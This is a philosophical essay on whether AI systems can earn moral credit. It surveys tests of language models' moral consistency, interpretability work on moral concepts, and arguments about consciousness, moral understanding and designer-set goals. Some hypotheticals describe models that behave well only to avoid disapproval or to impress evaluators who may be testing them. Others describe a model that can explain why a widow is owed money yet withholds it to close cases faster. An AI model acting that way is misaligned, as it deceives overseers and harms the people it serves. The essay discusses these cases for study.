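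Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a model's comparisons are transitive, meaning that they fit a consistent ranking. They give the example of an agent choosing among military targets. The agent judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tank, that destroying the tank is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the religious site is worse than making the civilians watch. It might defend each judgment eloquently, but no ranking from bad to worse could have produced all three.

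The researchers gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories and asked which story was morally worse. Each story violated one of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's bodies, and came from an existing collection that people had rated for severity. Seven values make 21 pairs. The researchers assembled a set of pairs at each of six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets for each model and 60 in all. They measured the models' preferences by the probabilities of answering "1" or "2".

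In 36 of the 60 sets, the models' more probable answers formed a single ranking. Models followed such a ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only 8 sets. The researchers also allowed for models that have several rankings and use a different one each time. If such a model always judges lying worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, every ranking it uses must put lying above disrespect, so it should always judge lying worse than disrespect. Only 13 sets passed this test. GPT-5.2 did best overall, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

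Changing which story came first altered either the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments also depend on the order of questions, and they leave open whether the effect is larger in models.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This ranking resembled that of most people in an earlier study. But for these four models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Earlier studies that reported averages may therefore have found moral priorities that no model acted on.

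To pass, a model only has to compare particular wrongs consistently. It doesn't need a fixed order of values, so it could treat a serious betrayal as worse than a slight injury and a serious injury as worse than a slight betrayal. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better after deliberating. Wasson and colleagues treat a consistent ranking as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence, because a process with no moral content could also produce one.

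### From good judgment to a good motive

Huck Finn would do badly on many of these tests, because he judges that helping Jim is wrong and has bad reasons for thinking so. If Arpaly is right that he deserves credit anyway, good moral judgment isn't necessary for moral worth. It isn't sufficient either, since an ethics professor who cares about nobody could identify every relevant feature of a case and rank the wrongs consistently, but help only when students were watching.

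The tests matter more on the de dicto view. Sliwa requires an agent to know that its action is right, and a model whose verdict reverses when someone rewords the question probably doesn't know it. On the de re view, failing the tests counts against a model only to the extent that it shows that pain or need did not guide the model's action. Credit for one action also doesn't require much reliability. If the dog-lover can earn credit for a rescue he would not have attempted if his dog had been beside him, a model might earn credit for warning one customer about a price even if it would have failed to warn another.

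Libert and colleagues offer a more radical interpretation of their results, which is that each model's dependence on wording may be its policy, rather than noise that partly hides an underlying policy. If so, it would be hard to say that the model wanted anything for the customer, since no concern for her would explain why its choices changed with the wording.

Evidence of a model's motive would have to come from changing one possible reason at a time and observing what the model does. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade to the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when the price was trivial and 2 per cent of the time when it was half her pension. It was right to take the price into account, but these results don't show whether it was responding to the harm to her or to the likelihood that whoever read the conversation would disapprove.

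To test whether a model holds back from selling an upgrade out of concern for the customer or to avoid disapproval, we could vary each motive separately. Making the customer rich while keeping the price the same would remove most of the harm, and assuring the model that nobody would review the sale would remove the risk of disapproval. If the model held back only when the customer would suffer, and did so whether or not anyone would find out, we would have better evidence that it acted out of concern for her welfare. The assurance would have to be believable, because a model that suspected a test might still hold back only to make a good impression. We could then make holding back harder, for example by making the model's own task fail unless it sold the upgrade. The method of Mao and colleagues would be useful at that stage.

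### What researchers can see inside a model

Looking inside a model might help separate motives that produce the same behaviour. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the moral concepts of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. A network processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. For each concept, the researchers averaged the activations from stories about it and subtracted the average for contrasting stories. They treated the difference as a direction in the network, then measured how far real Reddit posts shifted the activations in that direction.

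In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions separated posts about its concept from comparison posts. Some separations were slight. At the reported minimum, a post about the concept scored higher than a comparison post just over 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others, but didn't create them.

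The researchers also used a tool that breaks activations down into narrower features. In one Llama model, it split the direction for care into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. This matters for good will because an agent can't want suffering to stop unless it represents suffering. The result is also evidence that a model can learn to represent suffering just by predicting what people write.

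A model's representation of suffering is relevant to its motive only if the representation affects what the model does. To test this, Yu and colleagues added a concept's direction to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concept, adding more of the direction steadily shifted the answers, and subtracting it reversed the effect. Adding the narrower features had similar or larger effects in most of the cases they tried.

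So these representations can cause moral answers, rather than merely reflecting the text. But changing a representation artificially doesn't show that it guides the model when nobody interferes, and a questionnaire doesn't show what the model would do with a customer's money. A deeper difficulty is that an internal representation of someone's need can guide an action without that need being what the agent cares about. If we could make a con man think harder about his victim's loneliness, his behaviour would also change predictably, because he would exploit that loneliness more.

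A better experiment would suppress representations while a model was deciding what to do. Suppose a model tells a widow about money that the company owes her, though this makes her case take longer to close. Researchers could suppress its representation of her hardship in some runs, and its representation of the possibility that she will complain in others. If it stopped telling her only in the first set of runs, then its representation of her hardship would be what led it to tell her. They would still need to check that they hadn't damaged its general ability to process the case, since a model that could no longer recognize a refund would stop mentioning refunds whatever its motives.

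Even a clean result would not rule out the possibility that the model responds to her hardship only because relieving hardship earned reward in training, and that it now treats relief as a means to something else. To exclude this, researchers would have to find out what else the model expected to follow from telling her, and remove it. The rusted gate example raised the same problem, but this network is much larger, and nobody has a complete list of the consequences the model might expect.

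## Whether credit requires consciousness or moral understanding

Suppose researchers established that a language model tells a widow about money a company owes her only because she needs it. Some philosophers would still give the model no credit. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that nothing can act for a moral reason unless it can feel pleasure and pain. Alison Hills instead holds that an agent deserves credit only if it understands why its action is right. A machine that understands but feels nothing might meet only Hills's requirement, while a person who feels a great deal but understands little might meet only Véliz's.

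### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, insult people and betray them just as we do, but they never feel empathy, guilt or anything else. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, since they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything.

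Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain has no knowledge from experience of what pain is.
2. Without that knowledge, it can't understand what it means to hurt someone, and it can't value anything.
3. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and they are not morally responsible for what they do.

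Véliz admits she can't prove the fourth premise, but adds that she can't prove it of rocks either. She illustrates the third with a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. In her view, the woman's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot doesn't want to relieve her arms and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

The second premise combines a claim about understanding with a claim about valuing, and the claim about understanding doesn't establish the one about valuing. A torturer knows from experience what pain is, but he doesn't value its absence in his victims. Véliz supports the claim about valuing separately, by appealing to Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally and that passions are needed too. She writes that the values of an unfeeling machine would be at most "items on a list", perhaps ranked by a number.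 This description fits the door agent quite well, since the agent gives the trapped character's freedom a weight of 3. But Hume's point shows only that an agent needs something besides beliefs. A desire might be enough, and on the reward theory a desire need not involve any feeling.

Véliz also appeals to Arpaly's account of praise. But Arpaly doesn't mention feeling in that account, and Semler lists her among the philosophers who deny that consciousness is necessary, at least for particular actions.

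Part of Véliz's case is out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and that people can only program it, but users now often change what a language model does by giving it an argument. Véliz could reply that the model still doesn't feel the force of the argument, but then her case depends even more on the second premise.

A woman who has never been able to feel bodily pain might check her son's bathwater with a thermometer because she has seen what scalding does to other people and doesn't want him to suffer. She would clearly deserve credit. Véliz, who doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, can accept this. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour, and the mother can work out something about pain from the fear and grief she has felt.

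Now suppose the mother can see and hear, but nothing has ever felt good or bad to her. She still buys the thermometer and gets up at night when her son cries, because she wants him to be all right. Véliz would have to deny her credit, which seems harsh. But it is hard to imagine this woman without imagining that she feels some warmth towards her son, so our sympathy for her may not be reliable evidence.

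Véliz points to evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous. Feeling pain may well help people learn to care about the pain of others. But the psychopaths can all feel something, so the correlation doesn't show that caring is impossible without feeling. Similarly, most people learn about distance by moving around, but that doesn't show that a paralysed person can't understand it.

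### Himma on pride and shame

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from two conditions that he thinks philosophers generally accept. A moral agent must choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it correctly in clear cases. For example, an agent must be able to tell that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Himma thinks both conditions presuppose consciousness, although neither is stated in terms of it.

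He supports this by arguing that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. It would therefore be irrational to praise something that wasn't conscious, however sophisticated its computations were.

This may be true of praise that aims to make someone proud. Semler accepts that such praise would be out of place for an unfeeling agent, but thinks the agent's action could still be praiseworthy. Himma defines moral agency in terms of accountability, so his argument leaves open whether an unfeeling machine could earn credit in the attributability sense.

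### Semler's case for agency without consciousness

Semler asks us to imagine philosophers helping engineers build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. She distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a mental state has when its content is available to other mental processes such as memory and reasoning. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which a zombie would have.

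Consciousness might be necessary for exercising moral agency on a particular occasion, or for having the capacity at all. Suppose a nurse turns back to a patient without knowing why and finds him struggling to breathe. If she turned back because she had registered the change in his breathing without being aware of it, she seems to deserve credit. This counts against what George Sher calls the "searchlight view", which he also rejects. On one version of that view, people are responsible only if they are consciously aware of the relevant features of the situation.

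The nurse is a conscious person, however, so her case doesn't show that a being without any consciousness could deserve credit. Semler mentions Sie, a philosopher who rejects conscious control as a condition on individual moral actions but still thinks moral agents must be conscious. Semler's article is about the capacity for moral agency, which is the important issue for a machine that is never conscious. Her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that consciousness isn't necessary for exercising moral agency either.

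Semler proposes four conditions for moral agency in place of consciousness. The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these don't feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for that reason, without any experience of believing it.

The second condition is having moral concepts, and the hardest case is the concept of pain. Semler argues that we think about other people's pain through a third-person concept, not through our own sensations. This concept includes the facts that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. An unfeeling agent could know all of these facts and lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Rodogno objects that no one can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions, and compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman who identifies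 colours with a device that measures light. Semler replies that the blind woman has the concept of red, even if she misses part of it.

The third condition is responsiveness to moral reasons. An agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons and be able to change its decision because of them. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that wouldn't injure anyone. He might notice that the quick route would injure the bystander but not count this as a reason against taking it. If he does count it and takes the slower route, he doesn't seem to need any particular feeling to do so. The fourth condition is moral understanding, for which Semler uses Hills's account.

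Semler recognizes that feelings often help people notice what matters and act on it, but she argues that something else could do the same, and points out that fear and self-interest also lead people to act badly. To the objection that moral understanding requires at least some experience of suffering, she replies that people regularly understand the importance of experiences they haven't had. Someone who has been sad but never depressed can understand that depression matters, even though she can't work out from her own sadness what it is like. We can't imagine what an octopus's pain is like, but we know it would be wrong to cause it.

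These examples are weaker than Semler suggests, because everyone in them has suffered in some way. Véliz expects such people to understand suffering they haven't experienced by extrapolating from what they have felt. And if depressed people can fairly complain that someone who has only been sad doesn't understand them, experience seems to matter. Semler acknowledges that her claim is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes, more cautiously, that defenders of the consciousness requirement must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

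Semler also considers whether moral motivation requires feelings. If people always acted to get pleasant feelings, she argues, psychological egoism would be true, and most philosophers reject it. But Véliz doesn't have to claim that people help others in order to feel good. A father may run to his injured daughter because he feels distress for her, but not in order to relieve that distress. Semler's better reply is that an agent without feelings could still want other people to be well off. This is possible only if desires don't require feelings, so the dispute about consciousness is partly a dispute about desire.

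Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. We can ask the same question about credit by imagining that the woman who jumped into the river for a child has a zombie twin who does the same, and that this time the child is real. The twin's brain works just as the woman's does, so on the reward theory it wants the child to live just as much. If only the woman deserves credit, this must be because of what she felt. But we admire her mainly for risking her life for the child's sake, and we would hardly stop admiring her if she told us she had felt nothing as she jumped.

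### A company that recalls its car seats

Some philosophers think corporations are moral agents, although a corporation has no experiences of its own. Suppose a company makes car seats for children, and its rules require a recall if the seats are dangerous and a recall would prevent injuries. Three directors vote separately on whether the seats are dangerous and whether a recall would prevent injuries. The first votes yes on both. The second thinks the seats are dangerous but a recall would be useless because nobody would respond. The third thinks a recall would reach everyone but the seats are safe. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the company recalls the seats, although only one director thinks it should.

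The company acts on a reason that most of its directors don't accept in full. If it deserves credit for the recall, an agent can deserve credit without having feelings of its own. But each director knows what it is to be hurt, and perhaps the company can respond to the danger only because its members understand it. Semler recognizes that corporations contain consciousness in this way and doesn't rest her argument on them. Many people would prefer to credit the first director, or whoever wrote the rules, rather than the company. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a machine with no conscious parts could earn credit.

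Semler doesn't think current systems are moral agents. In her thesis, she argues that they lack the mental states needed for intentional action. She also says that consciousness still matters in moral life. For example, people may find it easier to trust someone who would feel guilty about cheating them, and real friendship may require feelings on both sides.

### Understanding why an action is right

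In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) explains moral understanding with the example of giving to charity. Someone who understands why giving is good judges that it is good and grasps the reason, which is that it helps people in great need. On this account, grasping a reason means having certain abilities, and Hills (2013) lists six in *Moral Testimony*. Someone with these abilities can follow another person's explanation of why giving is good and explain it in her own words. She can conclude that giving to a charity is good when she learns that it helps people in great need, and she can identify that reason when she learns that giving to it is good. She can also draw the right conclusion and identify the right reason in similar cases, for example when a charity is inefficient.

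People can know what is right without having all these abilities. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognizing it. He can follow an explanation of why a particular remark was sexist, but he can't apply the idea to less obvious cases. He can learn that a man is sexist from women he trusts, but this won't teach him to recognize the next case, because moral understanding, like riding a bicycle, usually takes practice.

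Hills argues that morally worthy action draws on moral understanding. She imagines a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him it was right. Unlike Kant's grocer, he may have good motives. But he doesn't choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks it has no moral worth. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Sarah McGrath also argues that deferring to others on moral questions is incompatible with morally worthy action.

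Markovits disagrees, using the example of a patient who takes a medicine because his doctor recommends it. The doctor's advice gives him a good reason to take it, and he can do the right thing for that reason. Hills objects that this leaves no clear way to distinguish the patient from the doctor, who responds to how well the medicine works. But the doctor can have more expertise without deserving more credit. Peter, too, seems to deserve some credit if he stands up to a man he wouldn't have recognized as sexist without help. He cares about how women are treated, and he listens to them because he knows his own judgment is poor. Robert Howell offers a way to keep part of Hills's idea. He thinks an action based on moral testimony need not be flawed, but relying on testimony can reveal or cause a lack of virtue in the person.

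A machine that gave correct change only because its developers wrote a rule requiring it would have a weaker claim to credit than Peter, unless it cared about the rule's purpose. If it also understood why short-changing people was wrong, it could work out what to do when the till ran out of coins. Working this out would be good evidence of understanding, but the machine might still care only about keeping its customers.

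### People who can't explain and machines that can

Suppose a farmer sees that a joke about marriage has upset a recently widowed neighbour. He changes the subject and, for the rest of the evening, steers the conversation away from anything that might hurt the man. When his daughter asks why, he can only say that it seemed right. He can't explain in his own words why it was right, so he lacks some of Hills's six abilities, but he seems to deserve as much credit as a host who can.

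Sliwa thinks Hills confuses having moral understanding with being able to articulate it. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. She also argues that Hills can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. The farmer, for example, may have understood his neighbour at once because he had lost someone himself. Semler notes that, for Sliwa, emotional responses are only one way to gain moral understanding, so an agent without emotions might gain it in another way, though its understanding might be less rich.

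Hills could reply that the farmer has partial understanding, since he can draw the right conclusions in new situations. That seems correct, and this ability is the part of understanding that matters most for credit, because it shows that he responds to his neighbour's grief. But Huck judges that his right action is wrong, so he doesn't understand why it is right even in this partial sense. Anyone who gives Huck credit must therefore deny that credit requires moral understanding as Hills defines it.

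A language model may have the opposite problem from the farmer. Suppose a model explains very well why a company should tell a widow about money it owes her, then closes her case without telling her. Its explanation may be little evidence that the model understands why she should be told. Semler argues in her thesis that language models may produce what looks like reasoning by memorization or rules of thumb, and that most studies examine only the models' answers. Her evidence comes from models available up to 2024, so it may not apply to newer ones, but the facsimile problem could still arise. An adversarial test could make the money belong to the widow's sister instead and check whether the model's explanation changed in the right way.

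Even if the model passed such tests, its understanding might not be available when it handled refunds. A man may know that his wife is allergic to nuts and still buy her a walnut cake because he isn't thinking about the allergy. In Semler's terms, the model would lack access consciousness of the relevant facts at the time. This would be a failure of agency rather than of feeling, and engineers might be able to fix it by connecting the model's understanding to its actions.

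Alternatively, the model might use its understanding in deciding but still keep quiet because closing cases quickly mattered more to it. It would then resemble the psychopath Véliz describes, who can discuss moral arguments but has no moral convictions. On Hills's account, such a model would get no credit, because morally worthy action must be based on the agent's understanding.

### Which theories need consciousness

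Markovits's condition on motivating reasons does not mention consciousness, so it would exclude unfeeling machines only with an added premise, such as Véliz's claim that only beings with feelings can act for moral reasons. Hills's theory would need a similar addition, because Semler seems right that none of the six abilities obviously requires experience. The de dicto theories of Sliwa and Johnson King would exclude unfeeling machines only if moral concepts, knowledge or effort required consciousness. Rodogno's view suggests that moral concepts do.

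Whether Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of credit requires consciousness depends on what desire is. On their reward theory of desire, an unfeeling machine could have good will. Smithies's hedonic theory would by itself rule this out. Rozeboom's theory comes closest to including consciousness from the start, since the care he describes includes anxiety and distress. A defender of machine credit would have to show that care can exist without feeling or that a machine could earn credit through respect alone.

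## Whether goals set by a designer rule out credit

Neither people nor machines choose their first concerns. Even if a machine had all the feeling and understanding anyone could require, its designers would still have decided what it wants. If it tells a widow about her money because they made it care about widows, the credit may seem to belong to them. But anyone who argues that a machine's origins rule out credit must explain how people differ, or accept that people deserve no credit either.

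### Cheese and grapes

In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada argues that an agent built on reinforcement learning can't be truly responsible for what it does. He calls this view RL incompatibilism. By "responsible" he means that praise, blame or punishment would be appropriate.

Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which path leads to the cheese. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese. Now suppose that the reward function favours something bad over something good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

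1. A designer or biology fixes an RL agent's reward function in advance, and the agent's learning can't revise it.
2. An RL agent that acts knowingly and competently can't choose against its reward function.
3. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and it can't learn to have better aims.
4. An agent in that position is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.
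5. So RL agents are not morally responsible for what they do.

The first premise is about learning in general. A learning algorithm needs a measure of success and something it can adjust to score better on that measure. The door agent's reward weight *w* is part of its measure. The agent can learn a quicker way to the door from experience, but it can't learn that the character's freedom is worth 5 instead of 3, because nothing it encounters would count as evidence for that.

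Sripada allows that agents can acquire new loves. A boy may become devoted to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, because he innately enjoys displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. The team then becomes a source of reward for him, although nobody is born caring about it. Biology fixed in advance the basis on which he could form such attachments.

Sripada's argument doesn't rely on the more controversial claims made in older arguments against responsibility. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, which we don't control. Galen Strawson argued that to be responsible for acting on a desire, we would first have to be responsible for having it. But Sripada supports the fourth step mainly by appeal to intuition, and he says little in the talk that would persuade someone who thinks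 cruel people are to blame however they became cruel.

### Ways out that Sripada rejects

The cheese agent looks mechanical partly because it has few options. In a larger world, a complex RL agent could deliberate, make long plans and control its impulses. Sripada replies that it would still use these abilities to serve the same reward function.

Randomness doesn't make the agent responsible for its choices either. If it took the action it had learned to prefer nine times in ten and the other action one time in ten, it would sometimes choose grapes. It would be less predictable, but no more responsible for getting the grapes than if someone had bumped its arm.

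Engineers could also let the agent learn its reward function. A higher-order reward function would score the candidate functions, for example by how satisfied users were with the results. The agent might come to favour grapes this way, but its designers would have fixed the higher-order function, which would limit the aims the agent could knowingly and competently adopt.

Another proposal is to give the agent a formal aim, such as "do whatever morality requires", and the ability to work out what that is. The agent might begin with the principle that it may deceive others for its own benefit, find that it could not rationally will this as a universal law, and reject the principle. Sripada answers that another agent might start with the "devilish" aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. That agent could reason just as well and reach the same conclusion about deception, but the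 conclusion would not motivate it.

The last reply is that an RL agent with enough experience might reach the right aims from any starting point, much as enough evidence can bring people with different beliefs to agree. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed. Ann is 10 per cent confident that it is double-headed, and Bob is 90 per cent confident. After ten heads in a row, both should be more than 99 per cent confident, because ten heads are 1,024 times as likely if the coin is double-headed. With enough evidence, their starting points matter little, as long as neither began at 0 or 100 per cent.

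Sripada thinks Ann's confidence should instead be compared to what an RL agent learns about the value of its actions, which also improves with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard that makes one degree of confidence better than another. One such standard is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where lower is better. If Ann gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the coin lands heads, she scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Evidence changes her forecasts but not the scoring rule.

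These replies are good if the agent really aims at the reward function. But a trained agent acts on its learned values, which may not match that function, as when the door agent comes to value open doors instead of free characters. Sripada would call acting on such values a mistake. But if the engineers have deleted the reward function, it seems better to judge the agent by the values it still has. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, similarly locate a system's ethics in the stable dispositions of its trained policy rather than in the reward signal.

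This objection means that designers may have less control over an agent's aims than the cheese example suggests. It doesn't show that the agent is free, since training gave the agent those values and it can't choose against them either.

A larger difficulty is that the argument may also apply to people. Sripada thinks it plausible that people are RL agents too, but calls this an open empirical question. If they are, a machine is in no worse a position than a nurse who helps a frightened patient. Most of us are surer that the nurse deserves credit than that the fourth step is true, so we would have good reason to reject that step. If people are not RL agents, we would need to know what makes them different and how it lets them choose their most basic aims.

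### When someone could not have done wrong

Sripada's main case is an agent that does bad things, and conclusions about blame don't automatically extend to praise. An agent with a good reward function can't knowingly and competently do wrong. Denying it credit requires assuming that praise, like blame, requires the ability to do otherwise.

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, rejects this assumption. She holds that people who do the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if they could not have done otherwise, but that people who do wrong are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, describes two of her cases. In one, a swimmer sees a child drowning, recognizes that she has overwhelming reason to save him, and does. Being able to watch him drown instead would not have given her any more freedom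 worth wanting. In the other, JoJo learned his values from his father, a brutal dictator, and became just as brutal. Wolf thinks he is not responsible for acting on those values, because his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with them or correct them.

An agent with a bad reward function resembles JoJo. Wolf could therefore accept what Sripada says about such an agent and still give credit to one with a good reward function. But a good reward function wouldn't be enough, because according to Russell, Wolf also requires the ability to recognize the right reasons and act on them. The door agent does the right thing in its own grid, but it can't respond to what would make the same action wrong elsewhere. It would release a character quarantined with a deadly infection, because nothing in its tables could count against opening the door.

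The agent whose aim is to do whatever morality requires is a better candidate for credit. It can criticize its own principles and act on the better ones. Sripada's devilish agent shows that the ability to reason about morality doesn't guarantee good aims, but this doesn't count against an agent that has them. One could object that the good agent was merely lucky in its designers. Wolf accepts this kind of luck. She thinks responsible agents have to be a certain way, even though they could never decide whether they would be.

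An ancient author said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid replied that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which was "no more the work of Cato, than his existence". A follower of Reid could say that praise for a kind machine likewise belongs to its reward function. But Cato's constitution includes his love of justice and his judgment of what justice requires. If we set aside everything about him that he didn't make himself, it is hard to see who is left to praise.

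Wolf's asymmetry is a minority view. Russell quotes Gary Watson as saying that, as far as he knew, Wolf and Dana Nelkin were its only supporters. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that addicts escape blame because their rational powers are impaired, not because they can't do otherwise. This objection applies only to Wolf's claim about blame, and the case for crediting a kind machine relies on her claim about praise. Mayr (2019) also defends a restricted version of the asymmetry in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*. He distinguishes the role of moral norms in determining which actions are right from their role in guiding deliberation, and argues that responsibility for praiseworthy actions can't generally require that the agent could have acted otherwise.

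Philosophers who judge actions by quality of will can reach the same verdict more directly. Suppose two sisters sit up with a dying neighbour. One was selfish when young and worked for years to become kinder. The other has always been kind and never had to try. The first deserves additional credit for improving herself, but both are there because they don't want him to die alone. It would be odd to say that the second deserves no credit for her visit because she has always been kind.

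The kind words in a greeting card can express only the sender's concern, because the card has no concern for the person who opens it. A machine could be different, even if a designer set its goals. If it really wanted the person to be happy, its action could express that desire, whoever had caused it to have it. This supports giving the machine credit in the attributability sense, but doesn't settle whether anyone owes it gratitude.

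### Ann, Beth and the robots

Some philosophers think the origin of a desire can matter a great deal. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and spends twelve hours a day on it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann and then has brainwashers give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, so autonomy must depend partly on how a person came to have her values.

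Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. This makes their objection unusually hard to engineer away, because it concerns how the robot got these capacities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents are not autonomous with respect to an attitude if they can't get rid of it and did not themselves arrange to be stuck with it.
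2. A robot needs some attitude from its designers, such as a reward function to maximize, or it will have no motivation to do anything, including learn.
3. The robot can't get rid of this attitude, and it didn't arrange to have it.
4. So the robot's responsibility for actions rooted in the attitude is undermined.

Beth's case doesn't obviously support this conclusion. The worst part seems to be that the brainwashers destroyed values she had spent years developing, but a new robot has no earlier values to destroy. Mele anticipates this objection by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values that it can't shed. He counts those values as compelled too, although the devil hasn't bypassed any control the agent previously had.

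This extension seems to include a mother who never arranged to love her son and could do nothing to stop loving him. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt her on the ground that nobody programmed her, because they say the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent. Yet she deserves credit for getting up to comfort him at night. Being unable to give up a good concern doesn't seem to reduce the credit for acting on it.

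Manipulation may still reduce credit. Suppose the brainwashers turn a cruel man into a kind one, and an hour later he gives his coat to a stranger. We might hesitate to praise him. If he is still giving away coats twenty years later, and has thought about why, our hesitation seems out of place, even though the brainwashing is still why he is kind. Perhaps we hesitate at first because his new concern for others hasn't had time to affect the rest of his life, and we aren't sure how deep it goes.

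### How upbringing differs from training

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing form people just as engineers form robots. They answer with the story of a boy whose father, a tyrannical soldier, brings him up to admire war. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy and begins to question his values. He eventually gives up nearly all of them and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt whether we can even imagine the same story about a robot.

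The son seems to have something that JoJo lacks. But if Sripada is right about people, the son didn't escape his reward function. His father taught him to admire war, but biology had also given him sympathy and a dislike of bloodshed, which eventually turned him against what he had learned. His father controlled much of his upbringing but not what he could come to care about.

This suggests a difference between bringing up a child and training a simple machine. Parents do not choose all the concerns their child has. A girl who wants approval, dislikes being shouted at and feels sorry for her brother can use each of these concerns to resist some of what her parents teach her. The door agent's designers choose its rewards and build the only environment it will ever encounter, so nothing in it could lead it to resist their plans.

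This difference is only a matter of degree, however, and it is smaller for a language model. Its developers choose the final stages of training, but the text it learned from records the concerns of millions of people who disagreed with one another and with the developers. After later training to close cases quickly, the model may still know all the arguments for telling the widow about her money, though it is unclear whether they could change what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä would say that this doesn't matter, because some of the model's attitudes must still come from its designers. But some of the son's attitudes came from biology, and Hakli and Mäkelä treat his conversion as a clear example of autonomy.

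### Evolving agents instead of designing them

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that artificial agents could in principle be moral agents, but thinks the usual ways of building them fail. He argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that designed systems normally can't meet both conditions.

Gudmunsen illustrates the first half with an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. It has an enormous database of situations and what people did in them. When it faces a new situation, it finds one that matches in every relevant way and copies what the person did. Gudmunsen thinks the machine responds to moral reasons as well as people do, but only by deferring to their judgment. Since its actions don't come from values of its own, it isn't autonomous. He suspects that many systems defer in this way, including those that learn from human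 feedback and perhaps language models.

A system that didn't copy anyone's decisions would still have designers. Gudmunsen considers another of Mele's cases, in which Diana, who can predict the future perfectly, assembles a human zygote so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later, and he does. In a stronger version, she plans everything he will ever do. Ernie reasons well and controls himself, so philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson would say that his origin doesn't affect his responsibility. Even Fischer, who thinks manipulating an adult can remove responsibility, regards Ernie as responsible, because Diana didn't override an existing mind.

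Gudmunsen disagrees, and tries to explain how Ernie differs from an ordinary man. He adapts an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an action as whatever has the strongest and most reliable causal connection with it. If you go home because you decided to, your decision is normally the source. You would have stayed out if you had decided to, and nothing else predicts what you do as well. Gudmunsen proposes that agents are not autonomous in doing something if the source of their action is something another agent did. In the stronger version, Diana is the source of everything Ernie does. Ordinary parents are not the source of what their children do, because they don't select their children's genes and so have no comparable control over what their children become.

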